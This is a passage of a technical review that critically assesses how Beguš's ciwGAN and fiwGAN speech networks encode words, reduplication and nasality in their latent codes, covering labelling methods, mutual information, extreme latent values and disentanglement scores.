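A five-way code carries 2.32 bits, and the words account for about two-thirds of it, compared with one-ninth for doubling. The comparison favours the words because Beguš set the word code to 2. When the reduplication code is set to 5, for example, 2 of 100 outputs are doubled in one case and 87 of 100 in the other. Beguš's other word experiments at the value 2 give about 2.0 of 3.3 bits for ten words with a one-hot code, and 1.3 of 3 bits for eight words with a binary code. The listener's labels did not account for the whole code in any of these networks.

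### When it is fair to assign meanings afterwards

Researchers have to match settings to words after training because the order of the code variables is arbitrary. Training could just as well have tied "rag" to the first variable. But a researcher with enough freedom in choosing matches can find one that looks good even in random output.

This danger is small for five settings and five words, which can be paired in 120 ways. If the code had no effect and the words were equally frequent, the best of the 120 pairings would fit only about a quarter of 500 outputs. Beguš's pairing fits 350 of the 500, or 70 per cent. He had even less freedom in the reduplication experiment, because there are only two ways to pair two settings with "plain" and "doubled", and he had built the recordings around this distinction before training.

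Beguš had more freedom in labelling the outputs of the network he trained on all the words in TIMIT, because he had no short list of candidate words fixed in advance. He listened to outputs from 70 of its 8,192 code settings. For 29 settings, most outputs were one clearly recognisable word. For about 27 others, the outputs shared a sound structure, such as "s" and "p" followed by a vowel, but did not form an identifiable word. The remaining 14 were unclear. Several outputs that sound like the same word are evidence that the setting is associated with that word, but a listener who has just heard the word in eight outputs may also hear it in an indistinct ninth.

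Assigning a word to a variable is more credible if the assignment leads to a prediction that could fail. Beguš predicted that if the fourth variable belonged to "oily", further training would make that word more frequent under it. With the same noise vectors after 19,244 rounds, "oily" had risen from 26 to 37 under that variable and "water" had fallen from 61 to 48. This modestly supports the assignment, but the match over all five words stayed at 70 per cent because "rag" fell from 98 to 92 and "water" from 84 to 78 under their own variables, offsetting the gain for "oily".

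His rule failed in the eight-word network with a binary code. It assigned "like" to the setting [0,0,0] because that setting produced more "like" than any other setting not already taken. When Beguš raised the code values much further, he concluded that [0,0,0] had no strong association with any word and that "like" and "year" probably shared another setting. The same test supported the other six assignments. The rule can assign a word to a setting even when the network has not learned to associate them, so researchers should allow "no clear meaning" as an outcome. Beguš did this for "rag" in the ten-word network, where the setting that produced the most "rag" outputs gave "rag" 21 times and "dark" 49 times.

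### Who labels the outputs

In the reduplication study, Beguš labelled every output himself. He considers the difference between plain and doubled words very easy to hear, and for most words it must be. But he acknowledges that two of the 25 word pairs he illustrates, both with a nasal consonant such as "m" or "n", are difficult because a very short copied vowel is hard to tell from the vibration of the consonant.

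Labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the main result. Errors that occur equally often at both settings make the measured effect smaller. If 5 per cent of the labels at each setting were wrong, the true difference would be about 42 points instead of 38. Only errors that depend on the code could create an effect, and it would take 38 of them, all favouring the effect, to account for the whole difference. The labeller's accuracy matters more for finer judgements, such as which words stayed the same apart from the added syllable.

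For the five-word network, a phonetically trained speaker of American English transcribed all 1,000 outputs from the two stages of training. She was not an author and did not know the exact details of the experiment. Beguš then sorted her transcriptions by fixed rules. Anything containing "water" counted as "water", including about 15 cases of "watery". Anything containing "ear" counted as "year" unless an "s" came directly before it. Written rules let readers see how borderline cases affect the totals. But Beguš adjusted at least one rule to fit the outputs. In the eight-word experiment, he widened the rule for "ask" to accept an "f" because so many outputs contained a hiss that could be transcribed as either "s" or "f".

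An outside listener who does not know what the researcher hopes to find is clearly better than the researcher. A listener who does not know which code setting produced the sound would protect the results most, but Beguš does not say whether his listener knew. He also gives no figure for how often two listeners agreed. Shuffling the files would hide the settings, and having a second person label some of them would measure agreement. Both steps would take little extra work.

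Labeling the output automatically avoids the need for a listener but introduces other assumptions. Chen and Elsner trained a neural network to detect nasal sounds and used it to label 3,840 generated English syllables. Their French recordings came with labels for nasal vowels but their English recordings did not, so for English they trained one detector for vowels and another for nasality, using nasal consonants as examples. They counted a sound as a nasal vowel when both detectors responded. If nasality sounds different in vowels and consonants, the English detector will miss some nasal vowels, which could account for part of the difference they found between the two languages.

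Pitch can be measured without a trained detector. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) trained three ciwGANs, each with four code variables, on Mandarin syllables, whose meaning depends on which of four pitch patterns, or tones, they have. They ran 2,460 noise vectors under all four code settings, again at the value 2, and used software to trace the pitch of the 9,840 outputs from each network. The code had a statistically significant effect on pitch in all three networks, but it explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in two of them. It explained 12 per cent in the third, which was trained only on male speakers.

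With thousands of outputs, almost any effect is statistically significant, so the size of the effect is more useful. Schenck and Beguš compare their figures with the original recordings, where the true tone explains 27 per cent of the variation in pitch. They conclude that only the male-speaker network consistently encoded the four tones. The comparison favours that network because the 27 per cent comes from male and female speakers together, and much of their variation in pitch comes from the difference between men's and women's voices. The true tone would probably explain more of the variation among men alone. Schenck and Beguš also point out that a code can represent other sound categories or the speaker's identity, which may be what happened in the two networks where it hardly affected pitch.

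### Reading the code from real data

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, from data to code, by giving the Q-network real data, which no code produced, and checking whether the codes it predicts correspond to categories that people recognise. If the Q-network relied entirely on a private signal that the generator adds to its output, its predictions for real data would be unrelated to their content, because real data lack that signal.

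Chen and colleagues used their Q-network to classify handwritten digits, with an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for guessing. The result shows that the code corresponded to visible shapes. However, the Q-network had an advantage because it shared most of its layers with the discriminator, which trains on real images.

The method may not find the digits every time. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment with the original settings gave inconsistent results from run to run. Different classes of the code produced overlapping digits, and the continuous codes also changed the digit. In every run the discriminator eventually classified all images as real, at which point it could no longer guide the generator. *Inferencing Based on Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports better results from a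 modified design that adds an encoder, a network that maps images to codes. Its accuracy on unseen digits averaged 96.6 per cent over ten runs, with little variation between them. An association between code and digit can therefore be stable, but one accuracy figure from one network is not enough to establish this.

The test is harder for ciwGAN, whose separate Q-network receives only generated sounds in training. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers in unsupervised acoustic word classification*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) gave such a network 1,067 real recordings of eight English words. None of these recordings had been used anywhere in training. Activity in the Q-network's fifth layer changed differently over time for "ask" than for each of the other seven words. This showed that the network's response differed between real words, but Beguš and Zhou gave no figure for how well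 it classified them.

A year later, Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, analysed the codes that the Q-network assigned to 1,067 unseen recordings of the same eight words. For most words, one code stood out. The AIC was 4,448.2 for a model without the code and 2,129.1 for one with it. By the conversion above, the code carries about 1.6 of a possible 3 bits of information about which word was spoken. This is impressive for a network that had never received a real recording, but well short of reliable recognition.

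Beguš and Zhou also trained a larger network with nine binary variables on 757,120 recordings of 508 words from audiobooks, and tested it on unseen recordings of 20 randomly chosen words. A word passed if the network assigned the word's most frequent code to it more often than to any other word. Four words passed outright, five tied with other words, and eleven failed. The criterion is strict, since a code that is wrong in one variable counts as a miss, and the errors were not random. The network also assigned the most frequent code for "still" to "state", "stand" and "stood". When three particular variables were all 0, 48 per cent of the words began with "s", compared with 5 per cent when all three were 1. The Q-network had learned something about the sounds of real words, even when it did not distinguish the words.

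These tests show that the Q-networks for digits and English words did not rely only on a private signal, but the networks could still have used one alongside the audible differences. To estimate its importance, researchers could compare how well the Q-network recovers the code from generated sounds with how well it classifies real words. A large gap could indicate a private signal, but real speech also varies more than generated speech, which alone makes it harder to classify. Beguš and Zhou do not report the Q-network's accuracy on generated sounds. In their earlier network, the Q-network randomly shifts its internal activity by a few time steps during training, which makes signals that depend on exact timing harder to read.

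Neither Beguš nor Beguš and Zhou report testing the reduplication Q-network on real speech. Even the training recordings could be used for this test, because that Q-network never received them. If it relies on doubling, it should put most of the 432 doubled words in one class and most of the 564 plain words in the other. If it relies on some other natural property, such as a slightly longer vowel, both classes will contain a mix of doubled and plain words. A few new recordings of three-syllable words without a copied syllable would then show whether it responds to doubling or only to word length.

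## Setting the code outside its training range

During training, a code variable is always 0 or 1, but afterwards a researcher can give it any value. Beguš often uses 2, 5 or 15, because the code's effect is then much easier to hear. In the reduplication network, changing the code from [1,0] to [0,1] raises the share of doubled words by 38 percentage points, while changing it from [5,0] to [0,5] raises it by 85. We need to know why large values have such a strong effect before we can use the larger figure to draw conclusions about the network's normal operation.

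### Origin of the technique

Beguš (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, developed the technique on noise variables before he worked with codes. He used WaveGAN, an audio GAN that Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018), in *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, adapted from an image generator. WaveGAN is also the basis for ciwGAN and fiwGAN, but it has no Q-network or code, only 100 noise variables between -1 and 1. Beguš trained it on 5,463 short stretches of speech from TIMIT, each taken from the start of a word. All contained a "p", "t" or "k" followed by a vowel, as in "pit", and about 10 per cent also had an "s" in front, as in "spit".

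To find out which of the 100 noise variables governed the "s", Beguš generated 3,800 outputs, found an "s" in 271 of them (7 per cent), and fitted statistical models that predicted the "s" from the variables. Seven variables stood out, and when he set them all to 1 or -1, the edge of the training range, 73 of 100 outputs contained an "s" or something close to it. A single variable could match this only at values much further from zero. With variable 11 at -15, 87 of 100 outputs contained an "s", and at -25, 96 did. Beguš notes that most researchers who had explored the latent variables of GANs before him had not used values so far outside the training range.

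Beguš also moved each of the seven variables from -4.5 to 4.5 in steps of 0.5 while keeping the other 99 fixed. The hiss of the "s" gradually became fainter and then disappeared, and the puff of air that follows a "p", "t" or "k" in words like "pit" often took its place. Beyond about 3.5 in either direction, the loudness of the hiss changed little. Inside the training range of -1 to 1, the statistical models had shown a nearly linear relation between these variables and the presence of an "s". Beguš concluded that the dependencies learned in that range continue outside it.

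To check this, he set 31 variables to 4.5 or -4.5, one at a time, and generated 100 outputs for each. Variables with a stronger association inside the range generally produced more "s" sounds outside it, and several of the weakest stayed close to the usual 7 per cent. Variables 41 and 98 were exceptions, producing many "s" sounds at the extreme value but losing the hiss once they were back between -1 and 1. Beguš left them out of his further analysis because the "s" might be a side effect of some other property, and the network had probably not encoded it in these variables during training. An extreme value can therefore produce an effect that the variable does not have within its training range.

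### Doubling at the value 5

In the reduplication network, Beguš replaced the 1 in the code with a 5 and counted again:

| Code | Plain | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| [1,0] | 78 | 22 |
| [0,1] | 40 | 60 |
| [5,0] | 98 | 2 |
| [0,5] | 13 | 87 |

Across the two settings with a 5, 89 of 200 outputs are doubled. The mutual information between code and label is therefore

$$I(c;R)=h(0.445)-\tfrac12\,[h(0.02)+h(0.87)]=0.991-0.349=0.64\text{ bit}$$

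At the training values, the code carries 0.11 bit of information about whether a word is doubled. Outside the training range, doubling accounts for nearly two-thirds of the information in the code, up from one-ninth. The additional half bit describes outputs that the network never produced in training and that the Q-network never had to classify, so the counts at the training values did not overlook it.

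The effect grows because the noise variables lose influence. When Beguš changed the code gradually from [1.5,0] to [0,1.5], the word changed from plain to doubled for only 45 of 100 noise vectors. If he used the same noise vectors at [5,0] and [0,5], at least 85 of the 100 must have changed from plain to doubled. Many words whose form depended on the noise at ordinary code values would then depend on the code at 5. Beguš later used values of this size to force a doubled syllable and an "s" into the same word.

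### Eight words at 2, 5 and 15

The technique had an even stronger effect in the fiwGAN that Beguš trained on eight English words, with three binary code variables and 97 noise variables. With the active variables set to 2, six of the words each had a code that produced them in 46 to 61 of 100 outputs, or 51 on average. He then raised the value to 5 for some codes and to 15 for all of them:

| Code pattern | Word | Outputs at 5 | Outputs at 15 |
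|---|---|---|---|
| [1,1,1] | dark | 93 | 100 |
| [1,1,0] | ask | 97 | 100 |
| [0,0,1] | carry | not reported | 100 |
| [0,1,0] | water | not reported | 100 |
| [1,0,0] | greasy | not reported | 93 |
| [1,0,1] | suit | not reported | 87 |
| [0,1,1] | year or like | both words | one unclear sound |

When the code was set to 15, the outputs for each code were also almost identical to one another, although the 97 noise variables still took random values. At 2, the same kind of variation had changed the word about half of the time.

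Some of these words were incomplete or slightly wrong. The outputs counted as "suit" had the right consonants, but their vowel was closer to the one in "sut" than to the "oo" of "suit". Those counted as "water" had only the word's main sounds, with a very short second vowel or none. In 13 of the outputs counted as "carry", the first consonant sounded more like "ts" than "k". Beguš labelled all of these outputs himself, and a listener who did not expect particular words might have accepted fewer of them.

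Two codes did not give a clear word. One of them, [0,1,1], was the code for "year" at the value 2. At 5, it produced both "year" and "like", and occasionally "water". At 10 and 15, it produced a sound that Beguš found hard to characterise, probably a blend of "year" and "like" that was closer to "like". Raising the value therefore did not simply strengthen the code's association with "year".

The other was [0,0,0], which has no active variable to raise. Multiplying it by 15 leaves it unchanged, so all its outputs come from ordinary training values. In 43 of 100 outputs, Beguš's listener transcribed an "s", "z" or "f", although the only word left for this code, "like", contains none of them. He attributes the failure to the lack of positive values in the code, and recommends training a fiwGAN on one word fewer than the number of codes, so that [0,0,0] doesn't have to represent anything.

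### Extreme values as underlying forms

Phonologists distinguish a word's underlying form, an abstract representation in the speaker's mind, from the many ways people pronounce it. English speakers, for example, pronounce the "p" in "pit" with a puff of air and the "p" in "spit" without one, but phonologists usually derive both from a single underlying "p". Beguš interprets his results in these terms. At ordinary values of the code, the noise variables make each output different. At 5 or 15, the code overrides them, and the prototype that the network associates with the code becomes audible. He explains the vowel of "suit" in the same way, saying that the prototype probably defaults to a more central vowel because pronunciations of it vary widely in the recordings.

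He extends this interpretation to the reduplication counts. Beguš and colleagues apply a version of it to whale calls, writing that each variable's main effect begins to dominate outside the training range.

The words produced support part of this interpretation. Five codes were already associated with "dark", "ask", "greasy", "suit" and "carry" at the value 2, and at 15 they produced those words much more consistently. We would not expect this if large values produced arbitrary sounds. Each code must have pushed the output towards its word at 2 as well, against the influence of the noise.

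The claim that the network stores a prototype is stronger, and the main evidence for it is that the outputs hardly vary when the code is set to 15. This evidence depends on the assumption that outputs would vary if the network had no prototype, and the generator's design gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### A simpler explanation for uniform outputs

Large inputs can make a generator's outputs uniform even if the network has no prototype. This explanation is an inference from the generator's design, not a finding from Beguš's papers or from experiments on his networks.

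Each layer of the generator calculates weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant, called a bias, to each. Every layer except the last then applies a ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer applies tanh, which maps every number into the interval from -1 to 1, the permitted range of the sound wave. Donahue and colleagues removed batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over many examples and could have counteracted a large input.

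Let $a$ be the value of the active code variable, $w$ the weights through which it acts on the first layer, $Vz$ the contribution of the noise and $b$ the biases. If several code variables are active at the same value, $w$ is the sum of their weights. The first layer then produces

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a\,w+Vz+b)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(w+\frac{Vz+b}{a}\right)$$

The second form is possible because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. As $a$ grows, the noise and the biases shrink relative to $w$. The same happens to the biases in each later layer, since the values arriving there have grown with $a$. The sound wave can therefore be written as

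$$x=\tanh\big(a\,g(w)+r\big)$$

where $g(w)$ is the signal that the layers before the tanh would produce from $w$ alone, with no noise and no biases. The remainder $r$ still depends on the noise, but it stays within fixed limits however large $a$ becomes.

Raising $a$ therefore adds a signal before the tanh that grows in proportion to $a$ and is the same for every noise vector. The noise is still present at that point, but once the signal is large, the tanh removes most of the differences between noise vectors, because its output hardly changes when its input is far from zero. The wave approaches 1 where $g(w)$ is positive and -1 where it is negative. This is true for almost any weights $w$, whether or not training has linked them to a word.

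A generator with two hidden units, one code variable $a$ and one noise variable $z$ shows the effect:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5a+z),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2a-2z+0.1),\qquad x=\tanh(h_1-h_2)$$

The table gives the result for two noise values, before and after the tanh:

| $a$ | Before tanh, $z=0.8$ | Before tanh, $z=-0.8$ | Output, $z=0.8$ | Output, $z=-0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | -1.7 | 0.66 | -0.94 |
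| 1 | 1.3 | -1.5 | 0.86 | -0.91 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the training values 0 and 1, the noise determines the output's sign, and the code barely changes the output. At 15, the output is 1 for both noise values. Before the tanh, the two results still differ by 1.6, as they would at 150. Nothing in this generator represents a prototype of "1". The weights 0.5 and -0.2 are arbitrary, and reversing their signs gives nearly equal outputs of -0.91 and -1.00 at $a=15$.

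### How large a value has to be

In the real generator, one code variable competes with 98 noise variables. Suppose that all first-layer weights have the same size but random signs, and that the biases are zero. Each noise variable is spread evenly between -1 and 1 and so has a variance of one-third. Their combined contribution to a unit typically has a size of $\sqrt{98/3}\approx5.7$ weights, while a code variable with value $a$ contributes $a$ weights. From these numbers one can estimate how many first-layer units are switched on or off in the way that the code alone would switch them:

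| Value of the code variable | Units that follow the code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 15 | over 99% |

If the code had no influence, the figure would be 50 per cent. Under these assumptions, a code variable has little influence when set to 1, has influence comparable to the noise at 5, and controls nearly the whole first layer at 15. This resembles the pattern in Beguš's experiments. But the assumptions are crude. Training probably gives code variables larger weights than noise variables, because the Q-network has to recover the code. If so, the code would dominate at smaller values.

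### Published work on distant inputs

Mathematical results on ReLU networks support the main step of this argument. Such a network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant within each one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses a lemma that a single such function describes the network's output once an input has been scaled up far enough. The lemma concerns scaling the whole input, while Beguš scales only the code and not the noise. The same reasoning applies because a straight path crosses finitely many regions and eventually stays in one of them.

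*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a trained two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line outside the training range. The output of a deeper network also becomes linear eventually, because the network has a finite number of linear regions, but not necessarily by a latent value of 5 or 15. The paper also reports that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the relation they have to learn is linear. This helps Beguš's technique, since the seven variables linked to "s" had a nearly linear effect inside the training range. The same finding implies that the technique is less reliable for features that respond to a latent variable in a more complicated way.

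Image classifiers have a similar problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers almost always assign a class with high confidence to inputs far from the training data. The confidence comes from the size of the input, so it is not evidence that the input resembles the class. When a generator produces uniform sound at extreme code values, the uniformity may likewise come from the size of the code.

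The explanation may not carry over to generators that use smoother functions than ReLU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives the example of GELU, which becomes linear for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. In a measurement, the output of a network built from GELU grew in both directions, although the function's shape might suggest that it would flatten out in one of them.

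### Weighing the two explanations

The waveforms Beguš shows for [0,15,15] are as alike as those for the other codes, although he could not identify the sound. If uniform output were a sign of a stored prototype, the network would have to store one for a blend of "like" and "year". The simpler explanation predicts uniform output for this code as for any other.

The loud "s" in his first experiment also fits. With variable 11 at -25, the hiss reached the maximum amplitude of 1 in all 100 outputs, as expected when the tanh is at its limit. The odd vowel in "suit" and the missing end of "water" could be features of a prototype, or they could appear because the noise and the biases, which normally help to shape the word, no longer have much effect.

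The simpler explanation accounts for the uniform outputs, but not for the fact that most of them were the right words. The outputs at 15 also hadn't fully reached the state it describes. A wave that was almost always at 1 or -1 would be heavily distorted, yet Beguš could recognise most words and describe their vowels. The noise also still affected the output for [15,0,0], which gave "greasy" 93 times and "ask" six times. The eight-word results probably arose because training had linked most codes to particular words, and large values both extended this link and suppressed variation for reasons unrelated to the words.

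Researchers could test this by applying extreme values to randomly chosen combinations of noise variables. If the outputs varied as little as they do for the codes, the uniformity of the codes' outputs would not be evidence of a prototype. In Beguš's test of 31 variables, several did not increase the number of "s" sounds at 4.5 or -4.5, so setting a variable to a large value does not always produce an "s". But he did not measure how much the outputs for each variable differed from one another. A more direct test would remove the noise and the biases from the generator, run it on the code alone, and compare the result with the supposed prototype.

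### All the words in TIMIT

Beguš trained a fiwGAN with 13 binary variables on all the words in TIMIT. Training used 54,378 recordings and took 179,528 rounds, about nine times as many rounds as for the eight-word network. Of the 70 codes he tested, 29 mostly produced one clear word. He set the active variables to 1.0 or 1.1 and noticed no substantial difference between the two.

Among the 70 codes, "we", "the", "dirty", "that" and "let" each had two codes, and "is" had three. Except for "is", each word's codes differed in only one or two variables. There were also signs that groups of variables represented individual sounds. For all six tested codes with three particular variables on and a fourth off, the outputs often began with a clear "k". Beguš did not reliably find an initial "k" with any of the other 64.

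When he raised the values well outside the training range, the speech became unintelligible. He notes that his smaller networks had behaved the opposite way. If large values reveal the prototype behind a code, the 29 codes with a clear word should have produced that word more consistently at those values, but the association was audible only near the training values. Extreme values are therefore not necessary for finding such an association, and they may not preserve it.

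This failure is consistent with the simpler explanation. Training shapes the sounds that the generator makes when the code variables are 0 or 1, and nothing in the objective requires $g(w)$ to resemble speech. It happened to resemble speech for most codes with eight words, but not with thousands. Distance from the training data may also contribute. On average, half of the variables in a code are on, so raising all the active ones to a given value moves the input further from the training data in a network with 13 variables than in one with three.

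### When extreme values count as evidence

A result from extreme code values supports a claim about how the network normally operates only if the effect is of the same kind and in the same direction inside the training range. Beguš applied much the same standard when he excluded variables 41 and 98.

The reduplication code meets this condition. Doubled words become more frequent when the code moves from [1,0] to [0,1] and when it moves from [5,0] to [0,5], and the added syllable is the same kind of change in both cases. The counts at 5 (2 and 87) therefore confirm that the code promotes doubling, but the counts at 1 (22 and 60) are the ones that measure the strength of the effect in normal operation.

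The evidence is weaker for Beguš's conclusion that each of the seven "s" variables probably has its own phonetic function. He bases it on values of about 4.5 or -4.5, where the variables produced hisses of measurably different quality. At the last value before the hiss disappeared, the only other level he compared, he found hardly any such differences. Because the variables act through different weights, we would expect them to produce different sounds at extreme values even if they do much the same thing in normal use. Measurements at 1 and -1, in outputs with a clear "s", would show whether the differences exist there.

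Beguš's word counts for the eight-word network start at 2, so even the lower of the two values is outside the training range. Five codes favoured the same word at both 2 and 15, so they probably favour it at 1 too. The code for "year" did not, so its output at 15 doesn't show what it does at 1. Labelling 100 outputs for each of the eight codes at 1 would show which word, if any, each one favours there.

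## Checking what else changes with the code

A code that reliably adds a syllable may also change the vowel, the first consonant or the pitch of the voice, or it may work only when the noise variables have suitable values. Measuring the size of the code's effect on one feature reveals neither problem, so researchers also have to record which other features change with the code, and what changes the original feature when the code is fixed. In a fully disentangled network, each latent variable changes only one feature.

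### The interpolation test

Beguš checked for side effects by changing the code gradually. He drew 100 noise vectors and held each one fixed while he moved the code from [1.5,0] to [0,0] and then to [0,1.5], in steps of 0.125. Each noise vector gave 25 outputs, for 2,500 in all. Of the 25 code settings, only [1,0] and [0,1] occur in training.

In 55 of the 100 sets, the word stayed plain or stayed doubled throughout. In the other 45, it changed from plain to doubled, and in about 25 of these the rest of the word stayed the same. Beguš counted even small additional changes as failures, such as the changed vowel when "nari" became "nanuri". Other failures kept little of the original word, as when "tiju" became "dadaji".

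Beguš concludes that in the majority of cases the code adds the syllable with no other substantial change. This happened in 25 of 45 cases, or 56 per cent, with a confidence interval of 40 to 70 per cent, so the true share could be below half. Only a quarter of all the noise vectors gave a clean change from plain to doubled.

The 55 sets without a change in doubling could also reveal side effects. If the code controls only doubling, the words should stay the same throughout each of these sets. If "tala" became "mala", the code would be changing something unrelated to doubling. Beguš does not report how often this happened, but his published outputs would show it.

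### Matches expected by chance

To judge whether 25 matches are many, Beguš calculates how many would occur if the network paired plain and doubled words at random, so that "kulu" could turn into "dadala". He assumes 243 possible doubled words, which gives each plain word a 1 in 243 chance of being paired with its own doubled form. The expected number of matches among 45 changes is then 0.2. The recordings actually contain 216 different doubled words, but using that number barely changes the result. He also tries a more cautious chance of 1 in 5, which requires only that the first consonants belong to the same group, such as "p", "t" and "k". This would give nine matches, still far fewer than 25.

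These figures rule out random pairing, but that was already unlikely. The generator is a continuous function, so a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in the sound wave. While the noise stays fixed, neighbouring outputs would resemble each other whatever the code controlled, even if it were loudness. A chance of 1 in 243 would be appropriate for two outputs with unrelated noise vectors, which are typically about 8 units apart in the latent space, but the two ends of the code's path are only 2.1 units apart.

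Beguš expects smaller steps to give even more matches. He is probably right, but this is a weakness of the measure. His remark suggests that he compared outputs close to the point where the extra syllable appears. Smaller steps make such outputs more alike, so the share of matches would rise along any path on which a syllable appears.

### Comparing the code with other directions

A fairer test would compare the code with directions in the latent space that are not part of the code. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment:

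1. Generate the outputs at the two ends of the code's path, [1.5,0] and [0,1.5], for each noise vector.
2. Fix the code at one of its training settings, choose a random direction among the 98 noise variables, and move the same distance of 2.1 units.
3. Label both pairs of outputs in the same way, noting whether the doubling changed and whether any other consonant or vowel changed.

A move of 2.1 units spread over 98 variables changes each of them by about 0.2, so most would stay within the training range. Moving the code and the noise by equal distances may still be an unfair comparison, because the code can have larger weights than the noise. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer* reports such a difference for a ciwGAN trained on nine words. A second version of the test should therefore use a distance that makes the values in the generator's first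 layer change equally in both cases.

If random moves preserve the rest of the word about as often as changing the code does, but rarely change the doubling, then the code has a special link to doubling, and the rest of the word is preserved only because the move is short. If random moves preserve the rest of the word much more often, changing the code has side effects beyond those a move of that size normally causes. If they preserve it less often, the code is unusually selective, as Beguš's interpretation requires.

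Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison for images. In their example with wall and floor colours, they moved in equal steps along each variable and along rotated directions. They used an image-recognition network to measure the visible differences between neighbouring images, then added these up. The total was lowest when the direction matched a single variable. They turned this total into a score for whole networks and applied it to 1,800 trained models. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.44 with a standard measure of disentanglement, or 0.72 among models that used more than four latent variables. The score can mislead because a network may get a low total by leaving out some features. For speech, researchers would also need a measure of how different two sounds seem to a listener.

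### Scores for disentanglement

When researchers know the true features of the data, they can measure disentanglement directly. *Disentangling by Factorising* proposes a score based on groups of examples that share one feature, such as shape, and differ in everything else. An encoder turns each group into latent variables, and the researchers note which variable varies least. In a disentangled network, this variable is different for each feature. The score is how often the variable correctly predicts the shared feature.

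A ciwGAN has no complete encoder, since its Q-network recovers only the code. Scores based on mutual information are easier to adapt, because researchers can calculate them from the generator's inputs and the labels of its outputs. One of them, the mutual information gap, compares the two latent variables that carry the most information about a feature $R$:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{I(v_1;R)-I(v_2;R)}{H(R)}$$

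Here $v_1$ is the most informative variable and $v_2$ the next. The gap is 1 if one variable fully determines the feature and no other variable carries information about it. For reduplication, the one-hot code has to count as a single variable, because each of its two parts determines the other. At the training values, the code carries 0.11 bit about doubling, whose entropy is 0.98 bit, so its lead over the best noise variable cannot exceed 0.11, far below 1.

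Another score, modularity, measures whether a latent variable carries information about more than one feature. Suppose the code carried 0.11 bit about doubling, 0.05 bit about the vowel, and nothing about two other labelled features. Its modularity would be

$$1-\frac{0.05^2}{0.11^2\times(4-1)}=0.93$$

on a scale where 1 is perfect. A code can thus have a low gap, because the noise also affects doubling, and still have high modularity, because the code itself affects little else. However, modularity only covers features that someone has labelled. A private signal or a slight change in pitch would not lower it.

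Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared six such scores on several image datasets. All except modularity tended to agree, though how closely depended on the data. No score can separate features that always occur together, such as doubling and word length in Beguš's recordings.

### Nasal vowels in English and French

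Chen and Elsner independently tested how ciwGAN represents nasality in English and French. Nasal vowels depend on the following consonant in English but not in French. So if a network's latent variables resemble a linguist's features, the network trained on French should have a variable for nasal vowels, and the one trained on English should need only a variable for nasal consonants.

Chen and Elsner trained their English network on 8,729 syllables, 3,159 of which ended in a nasal consonant. They trained their French network on 4,686 syllables, of which 1,031 had only a nasal consonant, 1,031 only a nasal vowel, and 47 both. They then used linear regression to find noise variables associated with nasality. In 100 random latent vectors, they set these variables to values from -5 to 5, first one at a time and then in pairs. They also trained two networks on data in which each type of syllable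 was equally common, using only syllables with the vowel "o" for French.

| Training data | Control of nasal consonants | Control of nasal vowels |
|---|---|---|
| English | mainly one variable | no variable found |
| French | mainly one variable, with some influence from another | two variables together |
| English, balanced | two variables together | two variables together, one of which also affected consonants |
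| French, balanced | two variables together | two variables together, which also produced nasal consonants |

In the English network, the regression linked seven variables to nasal consonants, but only two clearly controlled the consonants when Chen and Elsner changed them. When they changed both together, one accounted for most of the effect. Another seven variables were associated with nasal vowels, but none changed the vowels in a regular way. In the French network, nasal vowels tended to appear when one variable was positive and another negative, so changing only one of them would often have had no effect.

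Chen and Elsner report a simple correspondence between one variable and one feature in the English network, but not in the other three. They still consider ciwGAN a good learner of sound patterns, because the English and French networks treated nasal vowels differently, as linguists would expect. Balancing the data made the two languages' networks more alike, and the English network trained on balanced data produced some nasal vowels without a nasal consonant. How often each type of syllable occurs in the training data therefore influences how a network arranges its latent variables.

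These findings are limited because Chen and Elsner describe only one network for each dataset and relied on an automatic detector. Most of the values they set also lie outside the noise variables' training range of -1 to 1, where two variables may interact in ways they don't within that range. Their regression considers each variable separately, so the variables they did not select could include some that matter only in combination. They plan to look for more complicated interactions with other methods.

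### Two kinds of dependence on other variables

The French result resembles a logical "and", since both variables must have the right sign. A simpler kind of dependence can also arise if a generator adds the contributions of the code and the noise, and produces a doubled word whenever the total passes a threshold. The contributions never interact, but a change in the code will have no visible effect when the noise keeps the total far from the threshold. A large enough code value will produce a doubled word whatever the noise, whereas under a strict "and" no value of one variable can make up for the wrong sign of the other.

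The reduplication network looks more like the second case. Changing the code between [1.5,0] and [0,1.5] left the doubling unchanged for 55 noise vectors, but at [5,0] and [0,5], only 2 and 13 of 100 outputs, respectively, had the form that the code makes less likely. The classification is an inference from these counts, and the caution about extreme values applies to it too. Repeating the calculation with many noise vectors and several code values inside the training range would test it better.

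### What "one-to-one" could mean

Beguš describes a "near one-to-one correspondence" between the code and reduplication, which could mean three things. The first is that changing the code changes the doubling, which is true for many noise vectors. The second is that only the code changes the doubling, which is false at the training values because the noise often determines it. The third is that the code changes nothing except the doubling, which is partly supported by the 25 clean changes out of 45.

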